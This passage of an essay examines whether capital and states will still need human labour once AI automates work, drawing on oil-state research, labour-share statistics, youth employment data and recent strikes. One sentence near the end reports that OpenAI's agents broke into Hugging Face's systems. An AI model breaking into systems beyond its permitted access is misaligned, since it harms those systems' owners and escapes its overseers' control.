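Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Boix cites the American car industry, where average annual pay rose from $802 in 1914 to more than $1,600 in 1924. But American prices rose by about 70% in that decade, so real pay rose by only about a sixth. He also finds, in data for 1900–2017, that democracy is more common in richer and more equal countries. Some of his inequality figures for earlier years are backward projections from a statistical model, so his data are less certain for the period when most rich countries gave workers the vote.

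The timing also fits the theory poorly. After the First World War, 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men. By 1940 only 13 did, although assembly lines had kept spreading. The share of countries that were democratic then rose to around 60% by the early 2000s, just as computers were weakening the position of the semi-skilled workers on whom the theory depends. Boix suggests that globalisation, which hurt factory workers in rich countries, helped those in newly industrialised ones. He also denies that wars or unions can explain why incomes became more equal, whereas Thomas Piketty and others attribute much of the change to the wars.

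The first half of Boix's history undermines the simplest version of the restraint argument. Mill owners in 1830 depended on workers as much as any employers ever have, but they could treat each one badly because replacements were easy to find. Conditions improved when workers became harder to replace.

If AI mainly replaces less skilled workers, Boix expects inequality to rise unless education can keep up. If it can replace everyone, the divide will run between owners and all workers. Firms that employ few people may stop supporting schools and clinics that do nothing for their profits. Yet Boix thinks democracy is unlikely to collapse in rich countries, partly because wealth makes losing an election less painful. Paying a tenth of a large fortune in tax hurts its owner less than paying a tenth of a modest one. This reason for the rich to accept election losses wouldn't depend on anyone's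 labour, but it assumes that they want money mainly for what it buys.

### Unneeded in one place, needed in another

These histories show well how things happened and in what order. A landlord's letters, or turnover before and after a pay rise, can reveal motives that national statistics hide. But the histories can't be used to estimate how often owners behave this way. Historians also remember these episodes because they were dramatic, and employers who simply paid a bit more in a tight labour market gave them less to write about.

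In all of these cases, the wider economy still needed people. Evicted Highlanders could go to Glasgow, where factories were hiring, or to Canada, where settlers were scarce and land was plentiful. When oil replaced coal, miners' sons could work in car plants. Even the politicians who protected crofters in 1886 governed a country that depended on the labour of millions of other people, many of whom could vote and strike. The kelp case comes closest to a complete loss of the need for workers, because landlords who had once fought to keep their tenants had almost no further use for them. But it happened along one stretch of coast, and the people it displaced could sell their labour elsewhere, which would not be possible under full automation.

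## Cross-country evidence on governments that do not live off their citizens' work

The Highland landlords stopped needing their tenants, but the British government still lived off a working population. The governments of some oil exporters mostly don't. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because they live on rent, meaning income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) gives the usual definition, in which foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people work to produce it. Researchers have decades of data on several dozen big oil producers, so they can check statistically how rulers behave when their money doesn't come from their people.

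### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. They think governments and large companies look after ordinary people because these people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and because these people can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting.

Suppose a girl's schooling costs a government 100,000 euros and raises the taxes she pays over her life by 150,000. The government gains 50,000, so it has a reason to pay for her schooling even if no minister cares about her. If AI does the job she would have had, the government never collects the extra tax and doesn't recover what it spent. It now gets its money from AI companies, so it earns more by spending on power stations and data centres. She grows up with less education and no wage, so she has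 little to bargain with when she wants something from the state. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine answer that this doesn't provide the money to pay them.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil, by their figures, supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect AI to be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army.

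Drago and Laine acknowledge that countries can escape the resource curse. Norway did so through good institutions, and other countries can build economies that depend on many people's work. They therefore propose technology that keeps people economically useful, limits on the concentration of power, better institutions, and protection against catastrophes. They have less confidence in the threat of revolt, because a ruler can go back on concessions once the danger has passed and because AI surveillance and drones would make revolt harder.

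Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison for states. So does *Position* (2026), which proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use before they lose interest in their citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong for Oman, where deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, and also wrong for Saudi Arabia. Anyone who uses the comparison has to explain generous oil states as well as cruel ones.

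### Oil and democracy in 113 countries

Ross asked whether oil makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and tried to predict the score from the value of the country's fuel exports five years earlier, as a percentage of GDP. He also accounted for income per head, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the country's earlier score and the year.

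For every ten percentage points of GDP in fuel exports, a country's score was about a third of a point lower. At the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the 1990s, around 45% of GDP, the loss came to 1.5 points. The damage depended heavily on how rich the country already was. Ross worked out what his model predicts for a country of 20 million people that had no oil and then starts exporting 10 billion dollars' worth a year:

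| Income per head before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

These numbers are small compared with the differences between countries. On the same scale, Norway scored 10 and Saudi Arabia 0. Saudi fuel exports were about 34% of GDP and Norway's about 13%, so oil accounts for less than one point of the ten-point gap.

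Exports of food and other crops did not lower the score. This fits the idea that rulers neglect people they don't need, since growing coffee takes many workers and pumping oil takes few. But coffee income also goes to farmers, while oil income goes to the government, so the result doesn't show whether the need for workers or control of the money explains the difference.

Ross tried to find out why oil makes governments less democratic. Governments that relied more on personal and company taxes were more democratic, and controlling for these taxes shrank the oil effect by 17%. Controlling for government spending shrank it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. Most of the oil effect therefore remains unexplained, or these factors were measured too poorly to show their full role. The effect of taxes also weakened when he allowed two or three years for it to appear instead of one.

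### Comparing a country with its own past

Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when oil was discovered there in 1938, so researchers who compare countries may attribute its lack of elections to oil when the cause is older. One way to avoid this mistake is to compare each country only with its own average over time, a method called fixed effects. Ross tried it and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. But political systems change slowly, so 27 years of data on each country may include too little change for the method to detect an effect.

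In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to follow 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. When resource income was higher, democracy was lower in eight of these countries and higher in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main model, which covers 163 countries, more oil income went with more democracy.

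Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They object that following 53 resource-rich countries is like running a drug trial without a control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized much more. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the model of 163 countries, because many of them had no oil.

Andersen and Ross point out that no country produced even 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries studied contain too little oil income to measure its effect. Until about 1970, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced new contracts on the companies. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts governments' share of the profits at 50% in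 the early 1960s and 98% in 1974.

From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil democratised at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing more than $500 worth of oil per person. The difference remained when fixed effects were included. Andersen and Ross suspect that nationalisation caused it, but they say they can't prove this without better data on when each government took control of its oil industry.

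The size of the estimated effect depends on when the new era begins. An extra 2,600 dollars of oil income per person lowers democracy by one point out of 100 over five years if the era begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. The larger figure is probably too high, because 1984 is the year that fits the data best, and picking the best-fitting year tends to exaggerate an effect. Even with that year, Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy over time within authoritarian oil producers.

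The democratic wave of the 1980s and 1990s was strongest in Latin America and Eastern Europe, so some of the gap may reflect where oil-rich countries are located rather than the effect of oil. Andersen and Ross account for the spread of democracy within a region, which partly addresses this concern. However, *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without. Dunning argues that the rich in very unequal countries fear being taxed by poor voters, and that oil eases this fear by giving voters another source of money to spend. AI profits wouldn't reassure the rich in this way if the rich own the AI, because taxing those profits would mean taxing the rich.

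In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) narrows his claim somewhat. He considers the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, but that finding does not settle whether petroleum can undo a democracy.

### Windfalls and taxes

Drago and Laine's argument is about where a government gets its money, but most of these studies measure how much oil a country produces or exports. The two can differ a good deal, as they did in the decades before nationalisation. In *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) assembled better figures on government revenue for about 155 countries between 1990 and 2010, separating ordinary taxes from other income, most of which comes from natural resources.

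Countries that relied more on taxes were more democratic under every method, but the size of the effect varied enormously. The estimate is 0.3 with plain fixed effects, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 18.1 with the preferred, more elaborate method, which uses earlier values of each variable because democracy may itself affect revenue. The result deserves some caution because the estimate differs about sixty-fold between these methods, even though its direction never changes.

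When Prichard and colleagues split tax reliance into its two parts, they found fairly consistent harm to democracy from windfall income but no consistent benefit from taxes. More tax went with more democracy in some models and with slightly less in others, and the positive result disappeared once they accounted for other differences between countries. They also found that democracy predicts later tax revenue, so some of the link probably runs from democracy to taxes.

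The evidence is weak for the popular idea that taxpayers win a say in government because rulers have to bargain with them. The idea that a ruler with a windfall can buy off or repress opponents has better support. In the published version of *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) conclude that oil harms democracy over the long term, and does more damage than other minerals because governments are better at capturing the money from oil. If they are right, keeping people in taxable jobs would do little by itself to protect democracy while the government also had a huge income from AI.

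In both Ross's data and theirs, a tax on an AI company's profits would count as ordinary tax, just as a nurse's income tax does. A government could draw 90% of its revenue from five AI companies and, by this measure, look likely to become a healthy democracy. The comparison with oil assumes that such taxes would affect governments the way oil money does, which can't be tested with the data from these studies.

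### Norway, Alaska and Oman

Norway became independent in 1905 and had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades when companies found its first big oilfield in 1969. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden says its courts also worked well and its press kept watch on the government. The state puts its oil income into a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Since 2001 a guideline has limited normal government spending from the fund to roughly its expected return.

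Good institutions only partly explain how well Norway has handled its oil wealth, because the country has always depended on its citizens' work. About 70% of government revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas, much of it from taxes on work and on what workers buy. Oil has not made Norwegian nurses and electricians any easier to replace than Swedish ones. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but not how one would fare if it no longer needed its citizens' work.

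Alaska also held elections before it had much oil money. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Norway mostly spends its oil money on public services, whereas Alaskans get some of theirs in cash.

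Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the 2016 payment, reducing it to 1,022 dollars per person. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Mike Dunleavy then won the governorship by promising full dividends, but the legislature has kept paying less than the old formula provides. So even where every recipient can vote, a dividend has to compete with schools and roads for the same money. Alaskans can at least earn wages when the dividend shrinks, and they live under federal law and can move to another state. Citizens of a fully automated country could not count on any of these.

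Oman had neither elections nor a free press when its oil money arrived. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare it with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had roughly similar incomes from natural resources, a little over 8,000 dollars per person, and both had rulers who had held power since the 1970s. Child mortality fell by more than nine tenths in Oman. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109 deaths per 1,000 births, still above the African average, while the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a popular uprising, and Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the south.

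Citizens of the small Gulf monarchies have done well even though the oil industry needs little of their labour. These economies depend instead on foreign workers. Migrants make up close to nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where they work in construction, drive taxis and clean houses. For decades the law tied each of them to a sponsoring employer, whose permission they often needed to change jobs, and the state could deport them for striking. A Qatari citizen can have free health care and a secure government job even if the work is hardly needed, while the migrants who do essential construction work often live in dormitories.

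If being needed for work protected people, the builder would be better protected than the clerk. The builder has very little bargaining power in the labour market because his employer can replace him from Nepal within weeks, and the law stops him from organising. The clerk has political protection because he belongs to the group whose anger could bring down the ruling family. That protection would survive automation only as long as the group's anger remained dangerous to the family.

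### Soldiers and schoolchildren

Governments have needed people as soldiers as well as taxpayers. For *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected top tax rates for 20 countries over two centuries. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% before the First World War to 77% in 1918. Countries that raised mass armies increased their top rates far more than countries that stayed out of the war. Scheve and Stasavage found little sign that extending the vote had the same effect.

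Their explanation is that when the state forces poor men to fight while owners profit from war contracts, heavy taxes on the owners are a way to make the burden fairer. British labour leaders demanded the "conscription of wealth". In a related paper with Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue that railways had made mass armies possible, and that when accurate missiles and aircraft later made such armies unnecessary, this case for taxing the rich lost its force.

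War is also expensive, and a government that needs money quickly may tax the rich because they have it. The comparison with neutral countries can't fully separate the need for soldiers from the need for cash. The later fall in top tax rates also doesn't closely match the end of the draft. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, but its top rate was still 70% in 1980 before dropping to 28% in 1988. Even so, this is a rare case in which technology reduced a state's need for its people while they kept their votes, and if Scheve and Stasavage are right, voting was not enough to keep taxes on the rich high.

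The history of schools is harder to reconcile with this account. Drago and Laine assume that states educate people because educated people produce more. In a 2021 article, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan tested a different common belief, that democracy brought mass schooling, using data on 109 countries over 200 years. She found that becoming a democracy had little or no effect on primary school enrolment on average. In three quarters of the countries, most children already had access to primary school by the time the country became a democracy, and state schooling had begun almost a century earlier.

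Paglayan thinks rulers expanded schooling mainly to keep order. In later work, including *Raised to Obey* (2024), she shows that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars and uprisings that frightened them. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, the government built more schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763, well before it had factories that needed literate workers, whereas Britain industrialised first and set up state schools late.

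If governments set up schools to teach obedience, automation wouldn't remove their motive. A government that didn't need its people's labour might still keep schools open to teach children to respect it, but perhaps not to question it. AI surveillance could make schools less necessary for this purpose if it kept order more cheaply. Paglayan's evidence is mainly about primary schools. Universities and technical colleges, which came later and cost far more per student, fit Drago and Laine's account better.

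### How far an automated state would resemble an oil state

Governments receive oil money because they own the oil, but AI profits would go first to private companies. That is closer to the arrangement before the 1970s, when Western firms kept much of the oil money, and Andersen and Ross find no harm to democracy in that period. But those governments still had working populations to tax. A government whose citizens had lost their wages would have to raise its money from the AI companies or their owners. It might end up depending on a few firms rather than being free to act as it liked, though nationalising them would put it in a position much closer to Saudi Arabia's.

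The statistics also give little reason to expect established democracies to collapse. Ross's model predicts very small losses for rich countries, and Andersen and Ross point to other studies in which oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. AI companies are growing fastest in the United States, a rich democracy, so some of the gloomier uses of the oil analogy go too far. But this evidence is only partly reassuring, because every democracy in these data still needed most of its adults to work, even when oil gave its government extra money.

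Even the most repressive oil states need people to run the ministries and guard the palace. The Shah of Iran fell partly because his oil workers went on strike. Bahrain has gone further than most in doing without its citizens. Its Sunni royal family rules a largely Shia population and has long recruited police from Pakistan and elsewhere. When crowds demanded reform in 2011, it recruited more of them, Saudi Arabia sent troops and the Emirates sent police, and the protests failed. Bahrain's rulers still had to find and pay men who were willing to suppress the protests, and they relied on a neighbour whose soldiers obeyed orders. A government with automated police would need none of these people, and no country in the statistics has been in that position.

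## Labour and spending statistics on how far capital still needs people

The United States is a good place to look for early signs that owners need people less, because it has the largest AI companies and publishes detailed economic figures every quarter. In figures up to November 2026, the US economy still runs on human work and sells mostly to households. These figures can't confirm a claim about full automation, because the early stages look much the same whether or not the last jobs are eventually automated. For example, in the small growth model with nine units of machinery, workers still receive 90% of income when machines can do half of all tasks.

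### A record low, several times revised

American workers received 53.0% of what businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November. That is the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. The share averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5% since 2020 (S&P Global, 2026).

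The Bureau had announced a record low in August, when it put the second-quarter share at 52.9%, as Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reported. By September the figure was 52.8%. An annual revision of the national accounts then raised it, and the indexes in the November release imply about 53.4% for the second quarter. The new record low is therefore slightly higher than the old one. The Bureau planned to revise it again on 8 December. A half-point revision can hide a quarterly decline or create a false one, but it is too small to explain the fall since the 1980s.

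A bigger problem is how the series divides the income of self-employed people. Employees' pay is easy to count, but the income of a plumber who owns her business mixes pay and profit. The Bureau assumes that her work is worth the average hourly pay of employees in her sector and counts the rest of her income as a return on capital. If she makes 50 dollars an hour and employees average 40, a fifth of her income counts as capital income. If she makes 80 dollars and employees still average 40, half of it does, even though she does the same work with the same van.

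*Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (DiSalvo and York, 2026) estimates that this is roughly what has happened to the income of business owners as a whole since 1990. DiSalvo and York work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that tends to favour lower taxes on investment. They also object that the Bureau measures pay against gross output. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly 17 cents of every dollar of national income went to replace worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and about 10 cents went in taxes on production, imports and company profits. Nobody received that money as income, but the gross measure counts it in the non-labour share, so a new tariff lowers the labour share even if owners gain nothing.

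After removing both, DiSalvo and York find that employees' pay made up 68.3% of net income, compared with about 69% in the late 1940s and about 75% in the 1970s. Their correction is persuasive on the question of who is getting richer. Even with it, income that clearly belongs to capital rose from 13% of the net total in the late 1940s to 17% in 2000 and 22.6% in 2026. The gross measure is also useful here, because an economy that spends more of its output replacing chips and software every few years relies more heavily on machines, even if their owners are no richer.

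AI seems to explain little of the decline so far. DiSalvo and York place the largest jump in capital's net share in 2020 and 2021, before companies released tools such as ChatGPT. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the New York Fed, finds that the labour share has fallen 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, in much the same pattern as after earlier recessions. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said in Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom.

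The New York Fed economists also checked whether output had shifted towards industries that employ few people. An economy with more oil refineries and fewer hospitals would have a lower labour share even if no refinery or hospital changed how it worked. The economists found that almost all of the decline between 2019 and 2024 happened within industries, as firms paid workers a smaller share of what they produced. Automation, weaker unions or higher prices could each have caused this.

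### A smaller share and a stronger hand

Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) calls the labour share a barometer of who has the upper hand between labour and capital, but a fall in it can overstate the loss of leverage for some workers and understate it for others. Suppose a port takes in 100 million dollars a year and pays 60 million to 1,000 dockers. It buys bigger cranes, takes in 150 million and pays 45 million to 300 dockers. The labour share has halved, from 60% to 30%. But each remaining docker earns 150,000 dollars instead of 60,000 and handles five times as much revenue, so a strike by a few of them costs the port far more. The 700 who left have no leverage over the port, and the labour share doesn't distinguish them from the 300.

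The labour share can also rise while workers are losing bargaining power. The New York Fed economists note that before 2000 it usually rose during recessions. Profits fall faster than wages in a recession, which is also when workers are easiest to replace.

Autor and Kausik argue that a lower labour share does not mean lower pay. According to the Bureau, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.1%.

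The number of people who quit is a more direct measure of the power to withhold labour, since people seldom leave a job unless they expect to find another. ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 3.4 million Americans quit in September 2026 and employers laid off 1.6 million. Employers had 7.52 million openings. Workers were less confident than in early 2022, when around 4.5 million quit each month, but the figures show that employers still needed them. These totals cover all workers, though, so they can hide poor prospects in some occupations, such as junior programming, when prospects are good in others, such as nursing.

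### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing demand for some workers comes from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) combined ADP's records up to June 2026 with scores for how far AI can do each occupation's tasks. They find no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

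The 19% is relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these jobs have gone. For every 100 young people who were in exposed jobs, there would now be 89 if employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, and about 101 if it had grown by 25%. The gap was 15% in the data up to July 2025, so it has widened. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which collects evidence from several countries, reports that the decline is confined to occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, and experienced workers get most of the benefit.

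Critics have mostly looked for other causes. Many exposed jobs can also be done from home, and employers may be less willing to hire a beginner whom nobody can train in person. *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, a November 2026 paper that reviews the dispute, reports that Lambert and Schindler found a considerably weaker AI effect in some settings once they accounted for remote work, and that Fairlie and Wu found no distinct decline in junior hiring after chatbots arrived. Studies of Sweden, however, found declines like the American one. The European Central Bank, quoted in *The Capability Transfer*, says the evidence "does not yet allow this pattern to be attributed" to AI or remote work specifically.

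Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the gap remains when he excludes the whole technology industry and separates out the effects of remote work. This answers the simplest version of the objection, that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. The early timing is harder to attribute to AI. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, cites studies that found similar effects in America and Britain starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, when few employers had AI that could do a junior's job, and interest rates had been rising since the spring. AI could still explain why the gap kept widening steadily afterwards, which is the strongest evidence that AI plays a part.

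If the result holds, beginners have lost marketplace bargaining power, and they had the least to start with. Employers still need experienced workers, but if they stop hiring beginners, they will face the shortage of experienced checkers that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

Data on how many firms use AI are limited evidence of how far it replaces workers, because a firm counts as a user whether one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or software has replaced a department. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Among firms with revenue above a billion dollars, 40% told the consultancy McKinsey that they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of McKinsey's respondents saw any effect on operating profit.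 Slow adoption is some comfort to workers, but it may only be the lag that Song's model predicts between what AI can do and what firms use it for.

### Who buys the output

Household spending still accounts for more than two thirds of the American economy. It grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, while the economy grew at 4.3%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Multiplying the share by the growth rate shows that households supplied roughly 2.9 percentage points of the growth, or about two thirds.

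There is dispute over which households drive consumer spending. Reuters reports that higher-income households did the most to drive it because a rising stock market had made them wealthier. Moody's Analytics, a forecasting firm, estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of earners, households with incomes of about $250,000 or more a year, accounted for about half of all consumer spending, up from about 36% three decades earlier. People often cite this estimate as evidence that companies can do without ordinary customers.

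Moody's inferred spending from data on income and wealth rather than observing purchases, so any error in its estimate of how much the rich save also makes its estimate of their spending wrong. The government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, which asks households what they bought, puts the top tenth's share of spending at slightly less than a quarter. That is probably too low, since surveys reach few very rich people and respondents forget purchases. The true share is likely to be between the two estimates, a range too wide to justify quoting it to a decimal place.

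Even the higher estimate wouldn't show that capital no longer depends on wages. Most households on 250,000 dollars a year earn it by working, for example as surgeons, lawyers or engineers, or by combining two good teaching salaries with a side business. Concentrated spending makes firms less dependent on cleaners' wages and more dependent on consultants' salaries, but full automation would remove those salaries too. The statistic doesn't separate spending out of pay from spending out of dividends and capital gains, so it doesn't directly measure how much consumer spending depends on wages.

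Spending out of wealth is also less secure. Reuters reports that share prices fell recently, led by AI companies, and that other households are saving less and drawing on their existing savings.

### Growth from building AI

Investment in AI is the obvious candidate to replace consumer spending. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives the first official estimate for the third quarter, in which investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. The official statistics don't list AI separately, so any figure for its contribution is an approximation.

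If equipment of this kind and software each make up 2.5% of GDP, the equipment adds about 0.9 points to growth and the software about 0.2. Added before rounding, they account for roughly 1.2 of the 3.4 points in that first estimate, or about a third. This overstates AI's contribution to American output, because some of the computers and software have nothing to do with AI and many of the chips come from Taiwan. Imports count as investment when a firm installs them, but statisticians then subtract them from GDP because they were made abroad.

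Estimates also vary widely between periods. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that equipment and software of this kind made up about 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Consumer spending was weak then but strong a year later, and the share of growth attributed to AI shifted accordingly. Furman cautioned that without the AI boom, cheaper credit and electricity would have allowed other industries to grow more.

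The AI investment boom shows that owners can sustain demand for a while by buying from one another, as Tugan-Baranovsky said. Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* reports that some economists doubt that growth so dominated by AI gives a true picture of the economy, and that they point to the huge sums technology firms have borrowed to pay for the investment. Lenders expect to be repaid out of future sales. For now, the firms sell mostly to businesses that employ people and serve households, so repayment depends on the customers that the investment might one day replace.

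### How much work AI does at the AI companies

The companies that build AI are the most likely place to find machines replacing skilled people. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

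These figures come from the companies that sell the systems, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work those models led. Outsiders can't easily repeat either measurement.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how far people have become unnecessary. Suppose a programmer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes 100, and Claude writes 400 more, mostly tests and small tools that she would never have had time for. Claude's share is 80%, but it has replaced none of her work. If Claude instead wrote 80 of the original 100 lines and she wrote the other 20, its share would still be 80%, but the company might need far fewer programmers. The 26% figure is a better measure, since leading a piece of research involves some judgment, but Anthropic includes work that people supervise.

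Both companies still describe people as necessary. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In the wider economy, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Some of the work between writing code and releasing it, probably including review, sped up much less.

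So for now, the people who decide what to build and whether it works have become more important, as in the middle rows of the growth model, where wages peak at 70% automation. But the Anthropic figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and this bottleneck will last only until the models' judgment improves.

### Dockworkers, screenwriters and AI researchers

Three groups of workers have recently tried to influence how employers use automation, and they had very different things to withhold.

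About 45,000 American dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike on 1 October 2024 and closed East and Gulf coast ports from Maine to Texas. Two days later the employers offered to raise basic pay by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour, and the strikers returned to work while the two sides negotiated over automation. They reached a deal in January 2025, a week before the strike was due to resume, and members approved it the next month with almost 99% in favour.

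The contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human involvement. Terminals may introduce semi-automated cranes only with agreed staffing, and employers reportedly promised to hire more workers as these cranes arrive. This is workplace bargaining power much as Silver describes it. Donald Trump, then about to return to office, also helped by publicly siding with the union on automation. The ban protects jobs, some of which employers could already automate, since fully automated terminals operate in Rotterdam and China. When the contract expires, the union will have to defend the ban with a strike, and can do so only if the ports have not become easier to run without its members.

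Screenwriters had far less power to cause immediate damage, because studios have finished films and old programmes to sell and viewers hardly notice at first when the writing stops. On 2 May 2023, 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America began a strike that lasted 148 days. Actors joined them in July, which also halted most filming. The writers could withhold new scripts, and the studios had no other source of good ones.

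Under the writers' guild's 2023 agreement with the studios, nothing that AI produces counts as literary material, so a studio can't reduce a writer's pay or credit by giving her an AI draft to rewrite. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they are given came from AI. The guild valued the whole agreement at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike. It also won minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which protects jobs more directly than the AI clauses do. The studios can still use AI themselves, and the agreement doesn't settle whether they may train it on writers' scripts.

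Few workers in the world are harder to replace than employees of AI companies, and their employers compete fiercely for them. In July 2026 some of these employees signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter withholds no labour, but employers know that signatories could leave and take scarce knowledge to a competitor.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that the industry and governments coordinate on the pace of development. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither promise limits how fast the companies build new models. The employees can't be confident that they won even these promises, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that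 hosts AI models, that same summer, which gave executives their own reason to sound cautious. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, these employees are also training the systems that will weaken their bargaining position, and they have less time to use it than the dockers do.

### What people expect to lose

People who can't strike effectively may still vote, protest or support those who can. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India about what their jobs give them and how they feel about AI. Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

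Most people said they would give up their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their full salary, as the idea of mute compulsion would predict. But a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of their salary, and the proportion was similar among low, middle and high earners. When Jacobs classified workers by what they valued most about their jobs, 26% valued pay and benefits most, and a third valued the work for its own sake. The method somewhat overstates the share who valued the work for its own sake, because nearly a third of those classified gave several motives the same top score, and Jacobs put them in whichever of those categories was rarest overall.

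In his results, people who thought AI likely to replace them in their job were, on average, slightly less gloomy than others about its effect on their country's politics. Among workers who thought AI would take their job, 44% of those who valued the work for its own sake thought it would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for the money.

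People who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry were much more hostile. Hostility rose most among those who valued their work for more than the pay, which suggests that a guaranteed income might not calm them. British respondents with these fears also believed more strongly that the political system is rigged. Jacobs insists that these findings do not show cause and effect, since people who already distrust politics may be more willing to believe the worst about AI.

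In all four countries, people who expected to lose their own jobs were no more likely than others to say they would vote for a right-wing or populist party. If this reflects how people will behave, politicians may feel little pressure while AI replaces workers a few at a time, because those workers can still imagine finding another job in the industry. The pressure would come when whole industries cut jobs, and by then some workers would have lost the power to stop work.
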